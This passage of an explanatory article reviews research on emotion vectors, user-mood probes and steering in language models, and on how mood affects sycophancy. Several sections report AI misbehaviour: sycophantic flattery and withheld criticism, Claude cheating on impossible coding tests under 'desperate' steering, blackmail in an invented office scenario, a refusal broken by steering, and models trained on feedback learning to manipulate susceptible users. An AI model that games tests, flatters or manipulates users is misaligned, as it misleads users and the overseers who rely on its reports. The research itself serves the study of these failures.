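A test that changes only a number in the message is more informative. In one message, a user reports taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. The researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings varied with it. In a second version, the user feels great and the dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, although the messages differ by a single digit and neither contains a word expressing fear.

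Garg's text-only classifier, which matched the published probes for user attributes by counting words and characters, would have very few useful cues here, because the model has to combine the number with what it has learned about the drug. The result comes from a small set of hand-written prompts, but it is good evidence that the vectors respond to meaning. Here they respond to the danger of the situation, even though the user in the second version is delighted.

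Emotion readings also depend on the layer they are taken from. In early layers, the vectors mostly reflect the emotional connotations of individual words, so "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it give similar readings at the emotion word. In later layers, the reading for "not feeling" drops to nearly zero. A gauge that reads an early layer could therefore display "anxious" for a user who has just written that they are not anxious.

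### Results from open models

Outsiders cannot record Claude's activations, so the closest thing to a replication is a group of studies on open models, with different methods and somewhat different research questions.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) looked for the main directions along which activations in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral varied across neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express various emotions. They then compared these directions with activations from eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The direction for an emotion in the rewritten sentences closely matched its direction in the human texts, with average cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94.

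In Llama, the first axis again resembled valence. The second looked more like dominance, a person's sense of control, and arousal appeared only on the fourth axis, if at all. The researchers named these axes from the order of the emotions along them. Unlike the Anthropic team, they didn't compare the axes with human ratings, so the labels are fairly loose. Still, valence is the first axis in both studies, while the position of arousal seems to depend on the model or the method.

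The emotions were hard to identify even though the directions aligned well. Reichman and colleagues used simple classifiers to name the emotion in human-written texts, and average accuracy was between 39% and 47%. That is better than guessing among several emotions, but a mood gauge with the same accuracy would be wrong more often than right. The distances between emotions also changed from one collection of texts to another. This was most severe in the chat version of OLMo 2, where the distances were heavily distorted in about half of the layers.

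According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Tak and colleagues found linear representations of the emotions that models infer for characters, and Zhao and colleagues found representations of users' emotional states arranged in a hierarchy. Tak and colleagues located the emotion signal mainly in the middle layers, but Shu, Singh and ElSherief dispute this in *From Syntax to Emotion* (2026). They studied two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into thousands of features, each with a short description of the text that triggers it. They ran the models on 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotions.

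Features for grammar and formatting appeared in the earliest layers, followed by features for topics and situations, and then features for emotion. Shu and colleagues argue that a probe in the middle layers probably succeeds by detecting situations that go with an emotion. It might respond to a funeral, for example, rather than to grief. A language model sorted the features into these categories from their descriptions, so the boundaries are approximate. The study also found that emotions are unevenly represented. Disgust had few features of its own, and features for surprise were often active in texts about other emotions. A display with one equally sized bar for each emotion would hide that unevenness.

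Some studies extract vectors for the emotion in the model's reply rather than the user's emotion. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described everyday events to Llama-3.2-3B and instructed it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They paired each event with all six instructions, so the model might have to respond angrily to a successful product launch. Subtracting the average over the six versions leaves what distinguishes an angry reply from a frightened one. Switching off a few well-chosen neurons in each layer sharply weakened this signal, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. This is strong evidence for a mechanism that gives replies their emotional tone, but a vector for replying angrily does not necessarily detect anger in the user.

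A model can also fail to express an emotion that it may still recognise in someone else's message. When Wang and colleagues repeated the work on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for happiness or surprise produced the intended tone more than 92% of the time. The vectors for anger, sadness, fear and disgust did so less than 5% of the time, perhaps because safety training discourages such replies.

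### What the controls undermine

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, use their internal directions for emotions to judge if a text is positive or negative. The researchers extracted directions for eight emotions from each model using labelled Reddit comments. A probe given only the readings on these eight directions classified tweets correctly 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one, so the directions do contain information about whether a text is positive or negative.

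To test whether the models depend on their emotion directions, the researchers deleted the part of the activations along those directions. Accuracy on tweets fell by more than nine percentage points in both models, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. This suggests that the models rely on their emotion directions, but this result alone does not establish it.

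The comparison was unfair, however, because activations extend much further along the emotion directions than along random ones. In the larger model, deleting the emotion directions changed 8.1% of the activations' squared length, while deleting the random directions changed 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore shrank the emotion deletion until it matched the random one in size.

| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 0.5-billion model | 3-billion model |
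|---|---|---|
| Tweets: all emotion directions deleted | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Tweets: random directions deleted | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Tweets: extra loss from emotion directions at equal size | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| Film reviews: extra loss from emotion directions at equal size | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The extra losses on tweets remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once, though only barely in the larger model, while none of those on film reviews did. Even the effect on tweets may not come from emotion specifically, because deleting the emotion directions also deletes a good deal of plain positivity and negativity. Between 41% and 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative texts lies within the space of the emotion directions, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely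 emotional mechanism".

The study covers two small models from one family and a single task, so it doesn't refute the findings on Claude. It supports one step of Anthropic's method, which is removing the components found in neutral text. Doing so raised a score for telling emotions apart from about 0.61 to 0.88 or more, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After this step, adding the pleasant–unpleasant direction to the activations shifted the models' judgements more than any of 50 random directions did.

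Across these studies, the best-supported claim is that models represent valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a text is, in directions that carry over between kinds of writing. The controls weaken the case that a vector labelled "afraid" or "ashamed" adds anything beyond general unpleasantness. A gauge that measured only valence could show the café owner from the opening example that she feels bad, but she already knows that. To show her that the chatbot estimates she is afraid, rather than ashamed or angry, the gauge would have to distinguish between negative emotions. A test with only positive and negative labels can't show whether models use those distinctions.

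### The user, the assistant or the passage

In most conversations, the user and the chatbot have similar tones. A sad message gets a sympathetic reply, so a reading of "sad" could describe either one. To distinguish the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose mood would usually differ from that of a good reply. The middle column below gives the feeling a reader would probably attribute to the user, which the researchers did not measure separately.

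| What the user tells Claude | Likely feeling | Tone of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make them nervous | Nervous | Calm and understanding |
| Their boss fired them after 15 years, without warning | Shocked | Sympathetic, then practical |
| Claude's last response was useless | Annoyed | Accepts the criticism |
| All their retirement savings are now in a cryptocurrency | Hopeful | Concerned |
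| They have had chest pains for weeks, surely nothing serious | Unworried | Firm about the danger |
| They will drive all night after 24 hours without sleep | Unworried | Warns against it |
| They have to write yet another boring report | Bored | Upbeat |
| Honey from Egyptian tombs is still edible | Amazed | Shares the amazement |

Each message ended by asking what Claude thought. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop after the user's statement and again at the colon after the label "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Only a few tokens separate these positions, and the user expresses no new feeling between them. The correlation between the two sets of readings was r = 0.11, though it should have been much higher if the vectors held one steady estimate of the user's mood. In all eight cases, the reading for "loving" was substantially higher at the colon.

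The correlation would probably be higher in an ordinary chat, because the researchers picked messages that should make the two moods differ. A higher correlation wouldn't help the designer of a gauge. When an excited user is about to get an excited reply, the readings at both positions are similar, and nobody could tell from them whose excitement they represent.

The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over them. The readings at the colon predicted this average well (r = 0.87), and better than the readings at the user's full stop (r = 0.59). If all three correlations described the same set of readings, the two earlier positions would together predict the reply's tone almost perfectly. That seems unlikely, so the team may have calculated them over different sets. Still, the results show fairly clearly that just before the reply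 starts, the vectors have largely switched from representing the mood of the message to representing the mood of the answer.

Choi and colleagues trained their probes at the end of the prompt, which is a natural place to look for a model's representation of the user. A user's age is the same no matter who speaks next, but a mood reading from that position may mainly describe the tone of the coming answer rather than the user's mood.

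Part of the reading may not depend on the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training and found that the training had raised "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" at the colon and lowered "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were nearly the same for neutral questions as for distressing ones (r = 0.90). Without a correction for this baseline, a gauge could show some gloom for every user, much as the gender probes showed "male" for anyone who asked about pasta.

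Other readings reflect the subject matter or, like those of the mood probe in the minimal-pair tests, partly reflect the conversation's general tone. When a user asked whether it was safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, "afraid" rose on the words about heart attacks and strokes in Claude's reply. When another user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, "guilty" stayed active through much of the monologue.

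### Present speaker and other speaker

A gauge of the user's mood needs a signal that represents the user's emotion no matter who is speaking. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI, each assigned a random emotion, so an excited person might be talking to a melancholy AI. They then computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns.

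If Claude had a dedicated representation of the user's mood, the vectors for the person's emotion should have looked similar during both speakers' turns. They didn't. The person's emotion during the person's turns looked like the AI's emotion during the AI's turns. The model therefore seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is not:

| | During the user's message | During the chatbot's reply |
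|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present-speaker directions | Other-speaker directions |
| Chatbot's emotion | Other-speaker directions | Present-speaker directions |

For any given emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker directions are nearly orthogonal, so a strong reading on one implies little about the other. The arrangement isn't specific to chatbots, since the researchers got much the same vectors when they replaced the human and the AI with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story. They found no directions reserved for the human user or for the assistant, although they can't rule out that some exist.

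The vectors from the original short stories are mostly aligned with the present-speaker vectors. A gauge built from them would show the café owner's mood while the model processes her message, then switch to the chatbot's tone as soon as the reply began, without any change in its label. A designer could avoid this by switching to the other-speaker vectors at the start of each reply.

That would help only partly, because the other-speaker vectors seem to represent both the other person's feeling and some of the reaction to it. In one experiment, researchers added these vectors to Claude's activations after a plain greeting. The "other speaker is afraid" vector made Claude offer reassurance, and the "other speaker is angry" vector made it apologise. The present-speaker vector for "afraid" made Claude itself sound frightened and ask for help. Some of the other replies were odd, including one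 that welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership, so these examples are suggestive at best.

The directions themselves show a similar overlap. The present-speaker vectors closest to "other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For a frightened other speaker, they include "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "trapped" and "afraid", so the model may associate another speaker's fear with both protecting them and sharing the fear. For a nervous other speaker, they are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which might mean the model is prone to respond impatiently to nervous users. The similarities are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.36.

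In the paper's appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a general rule behind these pairs. For each emotion in the other speaker, they averaged the valence and arousal of the present-speaker vectors, weighting the closest ones more heavily. The two speakers' valence showed no relationship (r = 0.07), but their arousal was negatively correlated (r = −0.47), so an agitated partner tends to go with a calmer speaker and a listless partner with a livelier one. People often balance each other like this in conversation, and the researchers suggest that the model may regulate arousal similarly.

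They also point out that the pattern is purely geometric and may come from the dialogues, which Claude wrote. Claude may have followed its instructions better when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair. If the pattern holds in real chats, it could mislead anyone who reads the wrong set of directions. As the café owner became more panicked, the present-speaker reading during the reply might become calmer, and a gauge that labelled that reading as hers would show her calming down.

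### The search for a lasting mood

People's feelings usually outlast the sentence that expresses them. Someone who lost their job in the morning is still upset when they ask a chatbot that afternoon how long to boil an egg. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to find a probe that would detect a speaker's emotion at every token, including tokens where the emotion isn't relevant.

Each generated dialogue began with a description of how a character felt. In some, the character expressed the feeling, and in others the character hid it, discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about someone else's emotions. The probe classified the activations during that character's turns as one of 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

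| What the character does | Probe accuracy on test dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.71 |
| Hides it | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues, although these results look good even for hidden feelings. When they ran it on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low everywhere, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion.

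The neutral-topic result is probably the fairest of the five, because the researchers used existing neutral dialogues and generated only the description that came before them. In the other conditions, a model was given the emotion before it wrote the character's lines, so the wording could contain traces of it. The neutral-topic accuracy of 0.39 is still nearly six times what guessing would achieve, but the description stated the emotion outright, which users seldom do.

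Despite this failure, Claude still seems to have access to information about how people feel. In another experiment, the researchers described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each of them. When the word "her" referred to a calm friend, the reading for "calm" rose again in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to leave the information at the earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant. A lasting mood could also exist in a more complicated form that a weighted sum can't detect.

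Retrieval is efficient for the model but makes the user's emotion harder to display. Suppose the café owner says she is nervous and then asks three questions about her lease. The readings may be neutral during the questions, yet the model can still retrieve her nervousness from the earlier tokens when it begins its reply. A gauge that followed the current token would fluctuate, and would often show nothing just before her mood affected the reply. Averaging over the whole conversation would let long practical passages obscure one distressed sentence. Keeping the highest reading would leave "panic" on the screen long after she had calmed down.

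A designer could instead use an unfinished sentence about the user's feelings, like the one Chen and colleagues used for age, to make the model retrieve the mood. The experiment with the two people suggests that this would work. The reading would have the same weakness as the age reading, though, since the model may not use the retrieved mood when it writes about the lease.

### Feelings that a speaker hides

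Users don't always state their feelings, and some hide them. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, such as an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague. They used 15 emotions, generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairs of felt and displayed emotions, and computed vectors for the hidden emotion.

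The vectors mark what the researchers call emotion deflection, which is narrower than the speaker's inner state they had hoped to find. The anger deflection vector activates when people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well be angry. It has little in common with the ordinary anger vector, and about 80% of its length remained after the researchers removed nearly everything the ordinary emotion vectors can account for.

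Adding these vectors changed how characters spoke. In one example, David has just lost his grandmother, and a friend asks if she can help. Normally, the model had David say that he felt lost. When the deflection vector for sadness was added, he insisted that he was fine and needed to be alone. Subtracting the ordinary sadness vector instead made him sound cheerful.

The clearest example in chats was in Claude's own replies. When users insulted it, Claude answered calmly, and the deflection vector for anger was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a scam that cost a grandmother her savings, Claude expressed disapproval openly and the deflection vector was inactive.

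A mood gauge that used a deflection vector might detect an emotion behind the café owner's "I'm fine, just checking the numbers". But the vector responds when an emotion would fit the context and the words don't express it, which can also happen when the person really is fine. The deflection vectors also responded to some strongly positive messages, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so the gauge might show hidden anger when someone had warmly thanked the chatbot.

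### One message, token by token

The second Tylenol message combines these difficulties. A user who has just taken 8,000 milligrams says they feel "really great" and the pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the "terrified" reading for this message with the one when the dose was 1,000 milligrams. The table also shows what their other experiments suggest about a gauge that used the ordinary emotion vectors throughout.

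| Part of the conversation | What the gauge would show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels "really great" | Probably "happy" | Inferred from how the vectors respond to stated feelings |
| The digit that makes the dose dangerous | In early layers, no clear difference from the safe dose | Measured |
| The rest of the message, including the vanished pain | In late layers, more "terrified" than with the safe dose, perhaps mixed with "happy" | Measured for "terrified", inferred for "happy" |
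| The colon before the reply | A sharp peak in the extra "terrified", probably with "loving" | Measured for "terrified", inferred for "loving" |
| The reply | Probably concern and warmth | Inferred from the link between the colon and the reply's tone |

The user's mood may not have changed during this sequence. A gauge that sampled the first sentence would show a happy user, while one that sampled the last token before the reply would show a terrified user. An average over the message could be mild unease, which would reflect neither the user's mood nor how serious the danger is. Switching to the other-speaker directions during the reply might recover the user's happiness, or it might pick up the model's reaction to that happiness. The researchers did not publish that measurement for this message.

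If a user felt wonderful but described an overdose, a mood gauge would be correct to show "User is happy", but that label would leave out the overdose. "User is terrified" would be false, and the user would have good reason to think the gauge was broken and ignore it. "This message describes something alarming" would fit the late-layer reading far better, but it would describe the message rather than the user's mood.

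## How an estimate of the user changes the answer

When researchers change a model's estimate of a user's age, gender, education or social status, the model's answers change too. The evidence that estimates of mood have the same effect is more scattered and has one gap.

### Steering as a test of cause

A probe shows only that a model's estimate of the user's emotion correlates with its answer. If a chatbot omits financial warnings for users whom a probe classifies as nervous, the cause may be that nervous people give fewer figures or ask vaguer questions. Comparing more users doesn't help much, because mood and wording usually vary together.

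Steering separates the two. The researcher keeps the message fixed and adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model works on its answer:

$$x' = x + N\cdot v$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at one token and layer, *v* is the direction for the attribute, and *N* sets how far to push *x* along *v*. A negative *N* pushes the opposite way. The prompt's wording stays the same, so it can't be the reason for any change in the answer.

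The earlier probe example had activations (2, −1), weights (1.5, 0.5) and a probability of 0.92 that the user was male. A vector of length 1 in the direction of those weights is about (0.95, 0.32). Adding *N* = −2 times this vector changes the activations to (0.10, −1.63), which lowers the logit from 2.5 to −0.66 and the probability to 0.34. Moving the activations along a probe's own weights always changes its output, so we can only tell whether the model uses the direction by checking whether its answer changes too.

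Strong steering can also make a model lose track of the question. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people, and steered it with the vector for "blissful" at strengths measured as a fraction of the residual stream vector's typical length. At a strength of 0.1, Claude still refused. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote cheerful sentences about making someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Someone who saw only the last reply couldn't tell whether the vector had changed Claude's attitude to the request or made Claude lose track of it.

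### Changing who the model takes the user to be

Chen and colleagues used steering on LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open chatbot in which they had found a user model. For each of their four attributes, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite kinds of user: an older adult or an adolescent, a woman or a man, a college graduate or someone with little schooling, a rich person or a poor one. GPT-4 then judged which answer fitted which user, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

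The researchers pushed the activations in layers 20 to 29 with *N* = 8 until the answer was complete. They had chosen these settings on a few other questions. They compared the vector from the reading probe, trained at the end of the unfinished sentence about the user, with one from a control probe, trained in the same way but on the last token of the user's message, just before the model responds.

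| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Best reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Best reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse than the reading probes at reading every attribute but better at changing the answers. They succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions, against 105 for the reading probes. They did better on all four attributes, though by only one to four questions each. Chen and colleagues suggest that control probes work better because their training activations came from many different requests, whereas the reading probes were trained on a single task, naming the attribute. Transluce's two decoders also differed far more in changing answers than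 in reading attributes, so a designer can't assume that the best vector for displaying an attribute is also the best one for correcting it.

The test makes an effect easy to find. It compares two extremes, so it can succeed when the answers differ only slightly in the expected direction, even if neither differs much from the normal answer. The researchers also picked questions where the attribute should matter, and pushing the activations at ten consecutive layers may move them further than any real conversation would. The results are good evidence that the model can use these directions when it answers, but they don't show how much its ordinary guesses about users affect its ordinary answers.

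In one of their examples, the chatbot's estimate of the user affected the facts in its answer as well as the style. When someone asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Many people on a tight budget would be glad to see cheaper connections first, but probably no one would want to be told that the direct flights don't exist. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues say that such significant, unobvious effects were frequent, but they didn't count how often steering produced a false statement.

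### An emoji and a turbulent flight

In the Hawaii example, the researchers imposed the change from outside. In a demonstration with Llama-3.2-3B, the change starts with an emoji, which a user might add. The demonstration comes from the same minimal-pair tests that compared emojis, typos and grammar. The user asks for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the gender probe reads "male" at 0.88. When the experimenter adds one emoji, the probe reads "female" at 0.90, and the answer focuses more on anxiety and reassurance.

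The emoji could have changed the answer directly, for instance by making the message seem more emotional. To test this, the experimenter kept the emoji and steered the activations back towards "male". The probe then read "male" at 0.998, and the extra talk of anxiety disappeared.

This is a single case, and the steering overcorrected. On the logit scale, the emoji had lowered the estimate by about 4.2, from 2.0 to −2.2, and the steering raised it by about 8.4, twice as much. A change that large might have suppressed the anxious tone for reasons unrelated to gender. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

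If the result did hold up, a display that showed only the user's mood would be incomplete. The user stated the same problem in both messages, but the emotional content of the answer apparently changed because of an estimate of the user's gender, which such a display would not show.

### Telling the model how the user feels

The best evidence that a user's mood changes the substance of an answer comes from experiments that put the user's feelings into the text. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions.

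The researchers first asked each model to judge a post presented as a stranger's, using five wordings of the question and taking the majority answer. They then sent the same post as the user's own message, without asking for an evaluation. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. When asked about "the narrator", one model called the conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the post came from the user, the model noted that jurors should be impartial. When it also had information that the user had been feeling sad, it said that some satisfaction was understandable.

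GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample. On the conflict posts, it checked whether a reply assigned the user any blame, so gentle criticism still counted. Even with no information about mood, the models often dropped their criticism when the narrator was the user. Claude did so for 28% of the posts where it had found fault, and Llama for 46%. The models rarely shifted in the opposite direction.

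The researchers then told the model that the user was in one of seven moods: sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. In one version, the system prompt (the background instructions a company gives its chatbot) included a description of how the user had been feeling, much as a memory feature might provide. In the other, the user mentioned the feeling in an earlier message, and the model replied before it received the post.

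With the system prompt, every mood made the models drop their criticism more often on average. Loneliness raised the rate most, by 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3, and joy raised it least, by 7.8. Gemini's rate rose more than any other model's, by 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. It had found fault with 164 of the 200 narrators, so it dropped its criticism of between 28 and 41 more of them.

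Claude's answers changed little when the system prompt stated the user's mood, but it dropped its criticism 16 percentage points more often when users themselves said they were distressed. The café owner is closer to the second case because she mentions her nerves in her own message.

On the unpopular opinions, by contrast, information that the user was sad, angry, lonely or distressed made the models more likely to drop their disagreement and take no position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. It rarely made them agree. When GPT-4o had information that the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into neutral replies rose by 63 points. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 posts to begin with, so this increase represents about 24 replies.

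Some neutral replies responded only to the least controversial part of a post. A user who complained about political hypocrisy, for example, might be told that online discussions can become heated. Others restated the opinion and called the issue complex, comforted the user, or changed the subject with a question. The language also became more empathetic for every model and mood. Replies that took no position had the highest empathy scores, so users might feel best understood when the model gave no opinion.

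This comes close to covert mood management as defined at the start, because information about the user's feelings changed the substance of the answers and the models didn't typically explain why. But the baseline contained no sentence about the user, so part of the effect may come from adding any personal detail. Even joy raised the rate by 7.8 points. A control with a neutral sentence, such as "the user has been cooking a lot lately", would show how much of the effect is due to emotion. Without that comparison, the 5-point difference between loneliness and joy is a safer measure of what a particular mood adds than the full 12.9-point increase for loneliness.

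Some of these omissions may not have been failures. People who post about a conflict on the first forum are asking for a verdict, but someone who shares an opinion while distressed may not want a debate, and a thoughtful friend might leave the argument for another day. The models were also told the user's mood explicitly. A mood that a model has to guess from typos and short sentences might have a smaller effect, or none.

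### Why benchmark scores barely move

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published a few months earlier, seems to point the other way. The researchers put short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of test questions in mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, general reasoning and social situations. One sentence for fear was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

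Adding an emotional sentence to a question hardly changed accuracy. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Paraphrasing the problems lowered the score more, by 1.5 to 6.6 points. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had little more effect than "I am afraid", and sentences written by people gave similar results to sentences written by GPT-4o. Accuracy changed more only on questions about social situations, and in no consistent direction.

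Some effects may cancel out in the averages. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose the emotional sentence separately for each question, and it matched or beat the fixed sentences' average score on all five tasks they tried. Still, these results give little reason to expect that a lonely user would get a substantially different answer.

What the studies measured explains the difference better than their choice of models does. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, which rarely says anything unpleasant about the person asking, and choosing an option can't comfort them. A post about a family quarrel gives the model a reason to hold back and many ways to do it. The studies also used different emotions. Zhao and colleagues mostly used an outburst about the question or the situation in it, whereas Li and colleagues described how the user had been feeling lately. Both studies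 included Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, though Li and colleagues found that it was among the models least affected by mood.

Whether a user's sadness changes a model's answer probably depends on whether a correct answer would contradict the user, not on whether the question is about fact or opinion. According to Li and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that expressions of sadness made models less accurate on factual questions and more likely to accept false beliefs that users had stated. In that study, a correct answer meant contradicting a sad person, which was usually not the case for the benchmark questions of Zhao and colleagues.

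This suggests that the café owner's nerves may not affect the chatbot's arithmetic. It could correctly calculate that her savings will last five months and still leave that out of its answer. A company that tested its chatbot by adding emotional sentences to math problems would miss this problem.

### Steering the emotion behind the reply

Text experiments show that a stated mood can change an answer, but they don't show which activations are responsible. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the activations directly by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors in conversations where users made very unlikely claims. They scored the model's replies for sycophancy and needless harshness.

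Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the replies more sycophantic, while subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made the replies harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one of the conversations, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. They painted a flood six months before it happened and are now scared to paint disasters. The table shows how steering at a strength of 0.1 changed Claude's reply.

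| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Explains coincidence and selective memory, suggests a sealed and dated test, and advises talking to someone about the anxiety |
| "Loving" added | Suggests that the painter may have extraordinary intuition, calls it a gift and recommends painting hopeful scenes |
| "Loving" subtracted | Gives much the same sceptical arguments more bluntly, without the advice about anxiety |
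| "Calm" subtracted | Swears, declares that the painter is having a breakdown and orders them in capitals to see a psychiatrist |

The "loving" reply is sycophantic. It makes the paintings less frightening by treating the predictions as real, which may comfort the painter today but do harm later. The colder reply keeps the normal reply's arguments but drops a piece of advice that was useful because the painter is afraid, even if the predictions are false. A control that only made a chatbot less warm might also remove useful advice.

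Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for a model that acts like a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly, or find a way to separate sycophancy from emotion. Their readings from unsteered conversations suggest that the two are closely linked at present. When a user said their dead grandfather communicated by flickering the lights, "loving" was strongly active while Claude acknowledged the comfort this brought, and weaker once Claude began to explain how brains find patterns.

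An emotion vector can change what a model does without changing how it sounds. In another test, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. On one of them, it cheated in 30% of attempts. When they added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, it cheated every time, though the example transcript they published shows no sign of desperation. The test involved programming rather than a conversation with an anxious person, but it suggests that someone who checks for mood management by looking for gushing language could miss it.

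Stronger steering doesn't always produce a stronger effect. When the team tested whether Claude would blackmail someone in an invented office scenario, the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate at low strength but lowered it at high strength, because Claude then revealed the secret to everyone instead of threatening to. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects that don't rise or fall steadily when steering models along valence, arousal and dominance. A slider for a chatbot's emotional state might therefore behave unpredictably towards its ends.

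Another possibility is to steer sycophancy directly instead of emotion. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried this on two open models, using cases where a user pushes back after the model has corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. In Gemma 3, the vectors for giving in on facts and on opinions pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.84), and either vector worked for both. In Llama 3.1, the two were almost unrelated (−0.11). Steering Llama with one combined vector cut sycophancy on opinions to 14% at best, while adjusting the two vectors separately cut it to 7%. For factual claims, the corresponding figures were 11% and 9%. A single "less flattery" setting could therefore work well in one model and only partly in another. Neither type of sycophancy includes leaving out bad news while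 saying nothing false.

None of these experiments changed the model's estimate of the user. The vectors for "loving" and "calm" mostly represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, which during a reply is the chatbot. When Sofroniew and colleagues added "loving", they changed the emotion behind Claude's words, not Claude's estimate of how afraid the painter was.

### Why training could reward mood management

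Suppose that users rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 10, and that one user in ten is anxious. A candid answer with bad news in it gets a 7 from everybody. A comforting answer that leaves the news out gets a 9 from anxious users and a 4 from the rest, who notice that something is missing. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of three policies:

$$\text{always candid: } 7 \qquad \text{always comforting: } 0.1\times 9+0.9\times 4=4.5$$

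$$\text{comforting only to anxious users: } 0.1\times 9+0.9\times 7=7.2$$

Comforting everyone is a bad policy, and training would discourage it. Comforting only anxious users earns the highest ratings, but the model has to be able to tell who is anxious. Training for high ratings would therefore reward a model both for estimating users' moods and for using those estimates to decide what to leave out. The gain in ratings is small, and nine in ten users would still get candid answers, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably miss the omissions.

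In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. Because the users were simulated and the researchers designed situations that rewarded manipulation, the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in commercial training.

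Training a model to sound friendlier may also change the substance of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). According to Li and colleagues, the training also strengthened the effect of sadness and other personal cues on the models' accuracy and agreement with users.

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, after widespread complaints that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The episode supports the first half of the argument, that training on approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't show that the model flattered people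 more when it estimated that they were sad or anxious. Users noticed the flattery at once because it was so widespread, and they might have taken much longer to notice if the model had flattered only its most anxious users.

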